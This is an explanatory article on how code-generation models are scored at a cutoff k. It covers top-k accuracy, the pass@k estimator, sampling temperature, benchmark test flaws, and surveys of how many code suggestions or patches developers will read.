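# How many code suggestions developers will read, and what that means for top-k evaluation

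## Ranked code suggestions and the scores computed at k

A code generator is a program that writes source code from some context, such as the unfinished line at a developer's cursor, a comment that describes a function, or a method with a bug in it. Most generators today are language models, neural networks that assign a probability to every possible next piece of text. One request can yield many different answers, which makes it hard to summarize a model's quality in a single number. An evaluator can count how often the first answer is correct, or how often at least one of the first five or the first hundred is correct. The number of answers the evaluator considers is the cutoff, k, which appears in the names of scores such as top-5 accuracy and pass@10.

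A score at k = 5 describes a developer's experience only if the developer looks at five answers and recognises the right one. It therefore helps to distinguish a candidate, which is any piece of code a generator produces, from a suggestion, which is a piece of code a tool offers to a developer. A generator may produce a hundred candidates for a tool that offers one suggestion.

How many suggestions a tool offers depends a good deal on its display. Older completion menus listed everything that could follow a dot, in alphabetical order. Svyatkovskiy, Zhao and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Pythia* that scrolling through such a list is often slower than typing the name. Their system, which Microsoft deployed in an extension to its VS Code editor, showed a ranked list instead, with the suggestions it rated best first. Newer tools write the suggestion straight into the file as grey text. Semenkin,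 Bibaev and colleagues (2024), in *Full Line Code Completion*, describe both displays in JetBrains editors, a pop-up window with many short suggestions and a grey line that usually holds a single longer suggestion. The VS Code documentation describes similar grey text for the assistant GitHub Copilot. To see alternatives there, a developer has to hover over the suggestion and use the "next" and "previous" controls.

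### How one request yields several candidates

A language model writes code one token at a time, where a token is a word, a symbol or a fragment of either. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it produces only one candidate. Producing several requires a different procedure, and the choice of procedure determines whether the candidates are ranked.

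Beam search produces an ordered list. Tufano and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Bug-Fixing Patches in the Wild*, used it in a model that turns buggy Java methods into repaired ones. With a width of three, the search starts by keeping the three most probable first tokens, which in one of their examples were "public", "void" and "private". It then extends each of the three with every token in the vocabulary, multiplies the probabilities along each extended sequence, and keeps the three sequences with the highest products. In that example, all three began with "public", so "void" and "private" were dropped. The search continues until every remaining sequence has reached its end. With a width of one, beam search is the same as greedy decoding.

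Each candidate that survives the search comes with a probability, so the candidates can be ranked without further scoring. *ENCORE* (2019), another repair system, therefore returns its patches in order of likelihood. Completion tools have used variants of the same search. *Big Code != Big Vocabulary* (2020) adapts it to build a ranked list of whole tokens from smaller fragments, and Svyatkovskiy, Fu and colleagues (2020) used it in *IntelliCode Compose* to complete entire lines of code.

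Repeated sampling gives an unordered set. The generator picks each next token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, and the evaluator runs it again for each new candidate, so the fifth sample is no worse a guess than the first. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. The model gives each token a raw score, and sampling at temperature T makes a token's probability proportional to exp(score/T). Near T = 0, the generator picks the most probable token almost every time, and the samples are nearly identical. As T rises, the probabilities flatten, and the samples become more varied and more prone to error.

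Getting a ranked list from a set of samples requires a further step to score and sort them, or software that picks one.

### Deciding whether a candidate is correct

Every score at k rests on a yes-or-no verdict for each candidate, and researchers reach that verdict in two main ways.

Exact match compares the candidate with a reference, usually the code that a developer wrote. *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which a candidate scores 1 if it is identical to the reference apart from spacing, and 0 otherwise. The test takes little compute and doesn't require running the code, but it gives 0 to correct code that is written differently from the reference. If the reference for "add one to every element of a list" is `return [i + 1 for i in l]`, then `return list(map(lambda x: x + 1, l))` scores 0, though it behaves identically.

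Softer measures such as BLEU give partial credit for overlapping text, but they can fail to separate correct programs from incorrect ones. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) computed BLEU scores for their samples in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the Codex models. The scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones.

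The evaluator can instead use unit tests, running the candidate on prepared inputs and accepting it if every output is as expected, whatever the code looks like. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) judged programs this way in *SPoC*, where they translated pseudocode into code. Chen and colleagues argued for extending the practice because developers themselves judge code by its tests.

Tests can let faulty code through if there are too few of them, though, and they can reject correct code if they are too strict, typically because they require details missing from the task description. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from changes to real open-source projects, after auditing a subset of tasks that models often failed. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct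 submissions. The company then recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests let incomplete fixes pass.

Evaluators still use exact match mostly for practical reasons. To run a completion from the middle of a large project, they must first install the project's dependencies and build the whole project. *Green AI* (2026) uses tests for small self-contained tasks but measures similarity to the reference for repository-level ones, because building complete systems would have limited the scale of the study. So two papers may both report success "at 5" but define success differently. Scores based on exact match will usually understate how often a developer would have found something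 usable, while scores based on tests that check too little can overstate it.

### Scores for a ranked list

Top-k accuracy is the share of tasks with a correct suggestion among the first k in the ranked list. Svyatkovskiy and colleagues reported a top-5 accuracy of 92% for Pythia on method calls from open-source Python projects. This means that in 92 cases out of 100, the method the programmer had actually called was among the first five suggestions, but it could have been anywhere from first to fifth.

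Mean reciprocal rank gives more credit the higher the correct suggestion is ranked. The score for each task is 1/r, where r is the rank of the first correct suggestion, so second place scores 1/2. These scores are then averaged over all tasks. Evaluators normally apply a cutoff here too. *Modeling Programs Hierarchically with Stack-Augmented LSTM* (2020) gives no credit beyond tenth place. Suppose the correct suggestions for three tasks are ranked 1st, 3rd and 12th. Top-1 accuracy is one third, top-5 accuracy is two thirds, and mean reciprocal rank with a cutoff of ten is (1 + 1/3 + 0)/3, or about 0.44.

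The cutoff k can be far smaller than the number of suggestions in the list. *Improving Code Autocompletion with Transfer Learning* (2021) replayed completions that developers had chosen in their editors and tested how highly a model ranked each choice. The menus averaged 99.5 entries for the programming language Hack and 26.3 for Python, but the study reported only top-1 accuracy, top-3 accuracy and mean reciprocal rank over the first three places.

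### pass@k and its estimator

For repeated sampling there is no first place, so the natural quantity is a probability. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k randomly drawn samples passes the task's tests. If a single sample passes with probability p, then k independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A benchmark's score is the average of this value over its tasks. Chen and colleagues took the measure from Kulal's group, whose results showed how much further attempts can raise the success rate. The top translation of the pseudocode was correct for 25.6% of programs, and a search that could compile up to 100 programs per task raised this to 44.7%.

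HumanEval, the benchmark released with Codex, made pass@k a standard score. It has 164 Python problems, each with a function signature, a description in English and an average of 7.7 tests. The OpenAI team wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on much of GitHub, where solutions to existing puzzles are easy to find. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. Pass@k is still in use, but HumanEval is now mainly of historical interest. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that a stricter version, HumanEval+, adds about 764 tests per problem. Even HumanEval+ no longer separates strong models. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, describes it as probably contaminated, meaning that its problems have leaked into training data, and useful only for comparison with earlier work.

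Nobody knows p, so it takes an estimate. The direct way is to draw k samples per task and record whether any passes. This is correct on average but noisy, since each task contributes a bare 0 or 1. Chen's group instead drew more samples than they needed, n = 200 for values of k up to 100, counted the c samples that passed, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

for each task. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The denominator therefore counts all groups of k samples, the numerator counts the groups made up entirely of failures, and the ratio is the share of groups in which a user would find nothing.

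The formula is an unbiased estimator, meaning that it is right on average. Any k of the n samples, chosen in advance, are independent draws, so the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^k. The ratio in the formula is an average over all groups of k, scoring 1 for a group that fails completely and 0 for any other, so its expected value is also (1 − p)^k. Chen and colleagues reach the same result in an appendix by summing over the binomial distribution of c.

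Estimating p by c/n and plugging it into the definition gives 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which is biased downward. This formula is equivalent to drawing k samples from the pool of n with replacement, so the same failed sample can use up two of the k draws. The bias also follows from the shape of the curve 1 − (1 − x)^k, which flattens as x grows. A batch with fewer correct samples than expected therefore lowers the estimate by more than a batch with equally many extra correct samples raises it.

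Suppose each sample passes with probability 0.3, so that the true pass@5 is 0.832, and an evaluator draws ten samples. Over many repetitions, the unbiased estimator averages 0.832, while the plug-in formula averages 0.760. The plug-in formula's error shrinks as n grows, so a laboratory that draws more samples will report a better score for the same model. In Chen's simulation, the gap had not fully closed even when n was more than five times k.

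According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the unbiased formula requires that the n samples be independent draws for the same prompt and that n be reasonably large relative to k. The paper criticises work that substitutes the number of test cases for n. Methods that make each candidate depend on the previous ones violate the independence condition. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) acknowledges this about its own search method, which deliberately generates varied plans. The formula still gives the chance that a random group of k from that pool contains a success, but this may no longer equal the success rate of a fresh run with k candidates. Beam search candidates are not independent because the search builds them together, so top-k accuracy is the appropriate score for them.

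### One pool of candidates, two answers

The difference between the two scores is clearest on a single task. Lee (2025), in *Statistics for AI/ML, Part 4*, works through an example with n = 10 samples, of which c = 3 are correct. The estimate of pass@1 is 3/10, or 0.30. For pass@5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five samples and C(7, 5) = 21 ways to choose five failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. The plug-in formula gives 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.832.

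(A careful reader may notice that 0.832 is the true value if p happens to be exactly 0.3, and wonder why the larger number should be the better estimate. Unbiasedness is a property of the long run. With three correct samples out of ten the unbiased formula overshoots for p = 0.3, and with one or two it undershoots, by just enough to balance.)

If a tool ranks these ten candidates and puts the three correct ones in 7th, 8th and 9th place, top-5 accuracy on this task is 0, and a developer who reads the first five suggestions sees only wrong ones. If the tool had put the correct candidates in the first three places, top-5 accuracy would be 1. Pass@5 is 0.917 for both rankings, because its formula contains only n, c and k, which don't depend on the order of the candidates.

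| Score on this one task | Correct in places 1–3 | Correct in places 7–9 | Average over all random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| pass@5 | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Top-5 accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0.917 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 | 0.14 | 0.54 |

As the right-hand column shows, pass@k equals the top-k accuracy of a tool that shuffles its candidates at random before showing them. On the same pool, a ranking that tends to put correct candidates first has higher top-k accuracy and one that tends to put them last has lower, but pass@5 doesn't show which kind a product has. When a study uses greedy decoding and reports pass@1 from the single resulting candidate, as *Compound Prompt Constraints* does, the two scores are the same because there is only one candidate to rank. They diverge from k = 2 onwards.

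### Why the score rises with k

Neither score can fall as k grows. The first six places of a list include the first five, so any task that succeeds at 5 succeeds at 6. For pass@k, going from k to k + 1 samples adds p(1 − p)^k, the chance that the new sample passes after all the earlier ones have failed, and that quantity is never negative. (Strictly, the argument for lists applies to cutting one fixed list at different points. A wider beam search can return a different list, and nothing guarantees that the wider search keeps what the narrower one found.)

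In practice, success rates rise steeply with k. Tufano and colleagues replaced most variable names with placeholders and counted a bug as fixed if any candidate exactly matched the developer's repair. For short methods, a beam of width 1 succeeded on 9.22% of bugs, width 5 on 27.33% and width 50 on 50.16%. For methods of 50 to 100 tokens, the figures were 3.22%, 13.12% and 28.55%. How well the model appears to perform therefore depends heavily on how many patches a developer is willing to read, yet the choice of k sometimes has little justification. *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation* (2023), for example, uses 1, 3 and 5 on the assumption that developers mainly use the top five outputs.

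Where the gains come from also changes with k. Chen's group printed three HumanEval problems on which a single sample from their largest Codex model passes with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Putting these into the definition gives:

| Chance that one sample passes | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
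| Mean of the three | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

The easy problem adds no further improvement after ten samples, and most of the improvement between ten and a hundred comes from the problem that the model almost never solves. The table also shows why evaluators must compute pass@k for each task and then average the results. Averaging first and putting 0.36 into the formula would give a pass@10 of 0.99 instead of 0.63.

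The ranking of two generators can reverse as k grows, because a small k rewards reliability and a large k rewards rare successes on hard tasks. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* gives a hypothetical example with three tasks. The first generator solves them with probabilities 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and the second with 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. At k = 1 the first generator leads by 53% to 13%. At k = 20 it trails by 67% to 84%, because it still almost never solves the first task. A developer who reads only one suggestion would be better off with the first generator, even though it ranks lower at k = 20.

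### Why the best temperature rises with k

The value of k affects how researchers set up the generator as well as how they score it. Chen and colleagues measured pass@k at several sampling temperatures and found that the best temperature for a 679-million-parameter model was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They explained that higher temperatures give more varied samples, and pass@k requires only one of them to be correct.

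Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, starts from others' earlier observation that the best temperature for a single task cannot depend on k. With independent samples, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one sample passes. This rises with p for every k, so the temperature that maximises p maximises both pass@1 and pass@100. The best temperature can change with k only when pass@k is averaged over tasks that respond to temperature in different ways.

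Jeong illustrates the mechanism with a small numerical model. Half the tasks are easy, and a single sample passes with probability 0.60 − 0.30t at temperature t. The other half are hard, with probability 0.25 + 0.15t. Raising the temperature lowers the pass probability on easy tasks twice as much as it raises it on hard ones, so t = 0 is best for one sample. With ten samples and a temperature near zero, at least one sample will almost certainly pass on an easy task, so making each sample slightly less reliable there does little harm. A small change in the single-sample pass probability p changes pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. This factor is 1 for every task when k = 1, but at k = 10 and t = 0 it is about 0.75 for the hard tasks and 0.003 for the easy ones. The best temperature in the model therefore rises from 0 at k = 2 to 0.32 at k = 3, 0.54 at k = 5 and 0.67 at k = 10.

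The best temperature usually rises with k, but not always. Jeong proves that it rises if a higher temperature helps hard tasks proportionally more than easy ones (or harms them less) and if each score has a single peak as temperature varies. He also constructs a case in which the best temperature falls. Four fifths of the tasks in this case are hard and benefit greatly from a high temperature, so the highest setting is best for a single sample. As k grows, the minority of tasks that high temperature severely harms has more effect on the score, and the best temperature falls.

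Measurements on recent models are consistent with different tasks having different best temperatures. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from four open models, on benchmarks that include the programming set LiveCodeBench. Nearly every question had a single best temperature, which was zero for some questions and positive for others. The harder the questions, the fewer of them shared an efficient setting. The optimal mixture of temperatures beat any one fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k, but most of that advantage disappeared when the single temperature could vary with k.

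Tuning the temperature to k is therefore sound practice for anyone who wants the highest score at each k. However, the pass@1 and pass@100 scores in a paper may then come from the same model at two different temperatures. When they do, the hundred samples behind pass@100 are a separate, more varied set drawn at the higher temperature, and the first of them is less likely to be correct than a sample drawn at the pass@1 setting.

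## Why researchers report success among several suggestions

Researchers have given four reasons for counting successes beyond the first answer. A top-k score can simulate the list of suggestions a tool shows its user, represent a programmer's repeated attempts at a hard problem, show the best a model can do, or show how much better ranking would improve results. Only the first reason assumes that a person reads up to k answers. Evidence about reading depth, the number of suggestions a developer reads before accepting one or giving up, can therefore support or undermine a cutoff chosen for that reason, but it has little bearing on the other three.

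### Repeated attempts

In the Codex paper, Chen and colleagues reported success among several samples because real programming tasks often involve "iterations of approaches and bug fixes". They approximated this process by generating many samples and selecting one that passes the unit tests. Nobody has to read the failed samples, because the tests reject them. A cutoff of 100 therefore limits computing time and doesn't imply that a developer would read 100 suggestions.

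The approximation is loose. Independent samples all have the same chance of passing, because none of them uses the earlier failures. A programmer learns something from a failed test, so their next attempt may be much more likely to work, though it may be no better if they are stuck on a wrong idea.

Systems that revise their own code show both patterns. Tian and Chen (2026), in *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation*, compared their system Specine with six other systems that generate and revise code over several rounds. Going from one round to ten raised the share of problems solved by an average of 48% for Specine and by 13% to 45% for the others, some of which stopped improving after about three rounds on one benchmark. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecCoder*, followed one model through five revisions of a program that divides a set of items into equal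 groups. The program passed 40% of the tests throughout, and the model eventually returned to an earlier, flawed approach. Pass@5 could be well above or well below the success rate of five such revisions, so researchers interested in performance over several rounds should measure it directly.

Tian and Chen report their results as pass@1, which scores only the final program Specine outputs. Specine may have generated and discarded several others first. A cutoff of one in a results table therefore doesn't mean that the generator made only one attempt.

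### The best a model can reach

A large k can also show whether a model can produce a correct answer at all. *Can Large Language Models Write Parallel Code?* (2024) treats pass@1 as the most useful figure for users but uses higher values of k to examine how models perform on harder prompts.

Finding a success among several samples also matters in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several programs for each task, and training makes the successful ones more likely. If every program fails, the model learns nothing from the task. In *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Tian and colleagues (2026) therefore drew 16 samples per task from a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and marked a task as resolved if any sample passed. Even among tasks that human annotators had classed as introductory, 59.62% remained unresolved, and the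 model resolved fewer than 7.2% of competition-level tasks. The team then had another model rewrite the descriptions of the hardest tasks so that more of them could produce a success to learn from. Because software checks every sample, 16 is a reasonable cutoff for this purpose, however few suggestions developers read.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples passes. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion measure of reliability, pass^k, which is the chance that all k trials succeed. If a single sample passes with probability 0.7, at least one of three passes with probability 0.973, but all three pass with probability 0.343. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. Baltes and colleagues recommend pass^k where consistent success matters, as with an agent that deals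 directly with customers.

### Room for better ranking

Chen and colleagues also interpret pass@k as the score of an oracle that has the unit tests in advance and picks a correct candidate whenever one exists. A real tool usually has to choose without those tests, so the difference between its score and the oracle's shows how much it could gain from better selection.

The difference was large for Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on self-contained functions. With one sample per problem, it solved 37.7% of HumanEval. When the researchers generated 100 samples and chose the one with the highest mean log-probability (the logarithm of the model's probability for each token, averaged over the program), it solved 44.5%. The oracle solved 77.5%. Ranking by mean log-probability therefore achieved about a sixth of the oracle's gain over a single sample (6.8 of 39.8 percentage points). Choosing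 by the sum of the log-probabilities instead of the mean could do slightly worse than choosing at random.

Researchers can conclude from these figures that better ranking is worth pursuing. The figures don't measure what users of the tool get, because users see only the suggestions that the existing ranking ranks highest.

### The argument from realism

In *Source Code Recommender Systems*, Ciniselli, Pascarella and colleagues (2023) argue that evaluations should score only as many suggestions as developers will read. They observed that researchers often score the top k suggestions, with k as high as 50, and asked developers how many they would inspect. Since 95% of the 80 respondents would inspect at most five, they advised researchers to set k no higher than five.

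The argument behind this advice has four premises, and different evidence would refute each of them.

| Premise | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|
| The tool shows a list of suggestions. | A display that offers one suggestion at a time, or a tool that edits the file directly |
| The developer reads the list from the top. | Eye-tracking or logs in which developers start in the middle or scan for a familiar name |
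| The developer stops at some depth. | Logs in which developers regularly read to the end, however long the list is |
| The developer recognises a correct suggestion on reading it. | Experiments in which developers pass over correct code or accept faulty code |

The first three premises alone imply that a correct suggestion below the stopping depth doesn't help that developer. A correct suggestion above that depth helps only if the developer recognizes it as correct. Otherwise, even a score with a perfectly chosen cutoff would overstate what the developer gains.

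In a completion menu, developers can often still reach a low-ranked suggestion, because typing another letter can remove the entries above it. Top-k evaluation does not account for this. Keystroke-by-keystroke recordings of whole completions would show how often it happens.

The other assumption is that developers read about the same number of suggestions whatever the task. They might read more when the code is tedious to write by hand or when the first suggestions are nearly right. If the correct suggestion is also ranked low on those tasks, a fixed cutoff would count some cases as failures even though the developer found the answer. Testing this requires data on both how many suggestions the developer read and where the correct one ranked for the same request.

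A developer who reads from the top follows the tool's own ranking, so the argument supports measuring top-k accuracy. *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation* chose its cutoffs to reflect how developers read suggestions, but it computes pass@5 from 20 unranked samples per task. Similarly, *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) defines pass@k over the "top k" candidates but uses a formula that ignores their order.

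### From fifty suggestions to one

Reported cutoffs have varied by a factor of a hundred. Ciniselli and colleagues cite a top-50 evaluation from the journal version of the bug-fixing study by Tufano and colleagues, in which a model using a beam of 50 repaired about half of the bugs in short methods. Fifty patches might be reasonable if a test suite screened them before a developer saw any, but that is a lot for a person to read.

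The Codex paper reported results for k up to 100. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still describes the usual practice as generating 200 samples per task and reporting scores at k = 1, 10 and 100.

Smaller cutoffs came into use for several reasons. *CoderEval* (2023), a benchmark of 230 programming problems, uses 1, 5 and 10. It drew only ten samples per problem because the Copilot plugin did the same, and because ten seemed more feasible than 200 given the cost and response time in practice. Its largest cutoff therefore matches the number of suggestions a real product generates, which may be far more than users read.

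Drawing so few samples also makes the score at the largest k noisy, because the unbiased estimator has no advantage over the direct method when n equals k. The same is true of pass@5 in *Knowledge-Aware Code Generation with Large Language Models* (2024), which draws five samples per problem. That paper reports pass@1, pass@3 and pass@5, and calls pass@1 the closest to practical needs. *Bridging Code Semantic and LLMs* (2023) uses the same three cutoffs and, like the structured chain-of-thought paper, states its authors' belief that developers mostly rely on the top five suggestions.

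By 2024 the main score was usually pass@1. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that most code models report it. *HPC-Coder-V2* (2024) explains that models now produced correct code more often, and that users want code that is right the first time.

The first part of that explanation holds for easy benchmarks. Tian and Chen left out HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems, because models already solved more than 95% of them with a single plain prompt, so more samples could add at most five percentage points. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the four models they tested (all released by 2024) solved between 2.4% and 23.6% with the same kind of prompt. Better models therefore don't fully explain why papers on hard problems also report only pass@1.

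Leaving out the higher cutoffs can hide a good deal. *TICoder* (2026) still reports 1, 3 and 5, and its results include two earlier methods for generating code within a large project, AllianceCoder and RepoScope. On CoderEval's Python tasks, with the model GPT-4o-mini, they scored as follows:

| Method | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllianceCoder | 48.70% | 51.20% | 52.36% |
| RepoScope | 37.61% | 49.13% | 52.57% |

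RepoScope trails AllianceCoder by 11 points at k = 1 but leads at k = 5, though by too little to mean anything. A developer who sees only one suggestion would be much better off with AllianceCoder. If tests could pick the right program out of five, the choice of method would hardly matter.

Papers also compute pass@1 in different ways. According to *PythonSaga*, the developers of StarCoder estimated scores from 200 samples per task for open models but from 20 for models available to them only through a paid interface. Li and colleagues generate one program per task at a temperature of 0.2. Tian and Chen use a temperature of 0.8, and Yin and colleagues use 0. A difference of a point or two between papers may be due to these settings.

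Not all researchers have moved to pass@1, either. *Beyond Pass@k* studies how to train models to produce several useful candidates at once, and it keeps pass@k as its main measure of correctness. That suits its subject, since a score at k = 1 wouldn't measure whether the additional candidates were useful.

### Where the claim about the first answer comes from

Several papers justify k = 1 by saying that developers look at only one answer, but the works they cite provide little support for this claim.

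*ClarifyGPT* (2023) describes a system that asks users questions when a programming request is ambiguous. The paper evaluates the system with k = 1 because, it argues, developers who receive k programs must read and understand all of them before choosing one, which is a burden, and in most scenarios they consider only one.

The argument is plausible, but the paper's experiment doesn't test it. Ten researchers and developers answered the system's clarifying questions about 140 ambiguous tasks. Each questionnaire also included the task description and some test cases. The participants never chose among programs, so their answers don't show how many they would have read.

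Tian and Chen say that *ClarifyGPT* and two other papers "demonstrated" that developers tend to consider the first program. The other two papers introduce Self-Debug, in which a model repairs its code using the results of running it, and Self-collaboration, in which a model plays the roles of analyst, coder and tester. Li and colleagues write that developers typically rely on the first solution, and cite the Self-Debug and Self-collaboration papers along with one on CodePRM, which uses execution results to guide a model's training. These three papers introduce techniques for producing better code, so they are unlikely to have measured what developers read.

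Yin and colleagues cite only the Codex paper for the claim that developers inspect one solution. In that paper, Chen and colleagues wrote that when a model is used for autocomplete, they would like to return just one completion so as not to overwhelm the user. This is a design preference, and they offer no data with it on what users do when given several suggestions.

The claim has become firmer as it has passed from paper to paper. *ClarifyGPT* argued in 2023 that reading several programs is a burden, and by 2026 Tian and Chen were citing that paper as a demonstration of what developers do. The number of papers that repeat the claim is also weak evidence for it, because Tian and Chen both co-wrote the paper by Yin's group, and two of the three works that Li's group cites are also in Tian and Chen's list. The papers that use k values of 1, 3 and 5 assume instead that developers rely on the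 top five suggestions. Both assumptions could be right for different tools, but neither set of papers distinguishes between tools.

A cutoff of one may still be the right choice for Specine, because it gives its user only one program. Evaluating it with pass@1 therefore requires no assumption about how developers behave when they have a choice.

### Advice in the 2025 guidelines

Baltes and 21 colleagues come close to this position in their guidelines for designing and reporting software engineering studies that involve language models. In the version current in June 2026, the choice of k depends on the task the model will serve. They consider pass@1 critical where a tool gives a single suggestion, and their example is code completion. Higher values of k, such as 2, 5 or 10, measure what a model can do with several attempts.

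For tools that support people, the guidelines add the acceptance rate, which is the number of suggestions users accept divided by the number they see. Under the guidelines, reviewers should also expect a justification for each metric. Pass@k shows why this is needed. According to the guidelines, it is popular because it is convenient and looks reasonable, but nobody has rigorously tested whether it measures what researchers intend.

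The advice fits a grey line of code at the cursor, where the developer sees one suggestion. It fits a completion menu less well, because a menu offers several. A score for a ten-entry menu should describe what the developer finds in it rather than what the model could do in ten attempts. The guidelines don't cover how to choose between k = 2, 5 and 10 for a menu.

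## How many suggestions developers say they would read

A direct way to choose between k = 2, 5 and 10 for a menu is to ask developers how far down they would read. A developer's answer is their stated depth. Four surveys published between 2016 and 2023 contain such evidence for code recommendations, single tokens, patches and lists of suspected bugs. The number five appears in three of them, but the results are less consistent than this suggests because the researchers asked about different things.

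### Ranked lists of code

Ciniselli and colleagues asked the question closest to top-k accuracy. They asked respondents to assume that a tool lists its most relevant recommendations first, and to say how many they would be "willing to read to find the right one". Of the 80 respondents, about 76 (95%) would read at most five, including about 45 (56%) who would stop at three. Only about four would look at a sixth.

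The researchers recruited 49 respondents from their own contacts and 31 through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon site where people do small paid tasks. The Mechanical Turk workers needed a good record on the site and received $10 after the team checked that their written answers made sense. Students and researchers could not take part. Respondents had an average of 9.7 years of programming experience.

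Neither group is a random sample of developers. Even if both were, 80 people would leave a good deal of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval is about 88% to 98% for the share who would read at most five suggestions, and about 45% to 67% for the share who would stop at three. Sampling error probably doesn't explain the first result, but most developers might not stop at three, since that interval extends below 50%.

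A bigger problem for anyone applying the result today is that 85% of the respondents used only their editor's built-in completion. The team ran the survey in four rounds of 20 people, and GitHub Copilot became publicly available only in time for the last round, in which five people mentioned it. The survey's welcome page described both ordinary completion and tools that write longer pieces of code, but the question itself didn't specify a length. Reading five suggestions could therefore have meant a second or two for method names or several minutes for whole functions, depending on what the respondent pictured.

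The survey supports the team's advice to treat five suggestions as the maximum, since hardly any respondents would read more. It gives less support for using top-5 accuracy to describe what a typical user gets. More than half of the respondents would stop before the fourth suggestion, so top-5 accuracy counts correct suggestions that they would miss. Reporting top-1 and top-3 accuracy as well would reduce this problem, and a score could also weight each position by the share of developers who reach it.

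### Satisfaction with the rank of a token

*Practitioners' Expectations on Code Completion* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger survey that measured something slightly different. The team interviewed 15 professionals and used their answers to design a questionnaire, which they sent to contacts at Microsoft, Intel, Tencent, Alibaba and other companies, asking them to pass it on. They received 611 responses and discarded 12 that took less than two minutes to complete. The remaining 599 respondents included 345 people in development and 173 who design algorithms. As in Ciniselli's sample, nearly everyone (96%) had used built-in completion, and only about 13% had used add-ons such as Copilot.

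For single tokens, 79% of respondents would be satisfied if the needed token appeared among the top three suggestions. The rest presumably want it in first or second place.

The 79% figure measures satisfaction rather than how far developers read, so it is better evidence of how good a ranking has to be than of where an evaluation should set its cutoff. A developer may be annoyed to find the right name in eighth place but still read that far because the name is long and hard to remember, while another may be content with third place and never look at the fourth. In the same survey, 34% of developers were unhappy with where their current tools placed the right token.

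Wang's team also asked which metrics mattered. Of the respondents, 79% supported accuracy, which in the paper means top-1 accuracy. Average rank and recall (the paper's name for top-k accuracy) each had support from more than 70%. On a five-point scale, the mean ratings were 4.19 for accuracy, 4.00 for average rank and 4.05 for recall. These practitioners seem to value all three metrics, which is a reason to report more than one.

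None of this applies to longer completions. For whole lines and blocks of code, the researchers asked how much of a suggestion people would change by hand. Of the respondents, 35% would change at most 20% of the code, 39% would change at most 40%, and the remaining 26% would accept changing more than 60%. Developers' effort on long suggestions therefore goes partly into editing. A suggestion that needs a small correction may still be useful to them, but exact match would count it as a failure at every k.

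### Patches and the limit of trust

A repair tool offers patches, which are code changes meant to fix a bug. In June 2021, Noller, Shariffdeen and colleagues asked practitioners how many generated patches they would review "before losing trust/interest in the technique" (*Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair*, 2021).

They too recruited respondents through Mechanical Turk and personal contacts. Only 34 of the 134 replies from Mechanical Turk were usable. Many of the others discussed annual percentage rates, which share the abbreviation APR with automated program repair. All 81 replies from company contacts were genuine. The team then excluded 12 people whose jobs were too far from daily programming, such as project managers and researchers. That left 103, of whom 78 were software developers. Only 15% were familiar with automated repair, so most respondents based their answers on a short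 description and a video.

The paper summarises the replies as 72% for up to five patches, 22% for up to ten, and 6% for "it depends". These figures add up to 100, so a reader could easily take them for three separate groups. They aren't. The chart behind them is cumulative, and each percentage includes everyone willing to go at least that far. The 22% who would review ten patches are therefore also part of the 72%. Subtracting each figure from the one before it gives the share of respondents who chose each limit:

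| Limit | Would review at least this many | Chose this as their limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 patch | 93% | 6% |
| 2 patches | 87% | 15% |
| 5 patches | 72% | 50% |
| 10 patches | 22% | 18% |
| 50 patches | 4% | 1% |
| More than 50 | 3% | 3% |
| It depends | – | 6% |

A second chart, from Noller and colleagues' conference slides, confirms this reading. It shows that 97% of respondents would let a repair tool run for ten minutes and 34% for two hours. The paper reports that 63% would not wait longer than an hour, which is 97 − 34. The same calculation for patches gives 93 − 22 = 71% who would stop at five or sooner. By coincidence, this nearly matches the 72% who would review at least five, so the paper's summary is nearly right on either interpretation.

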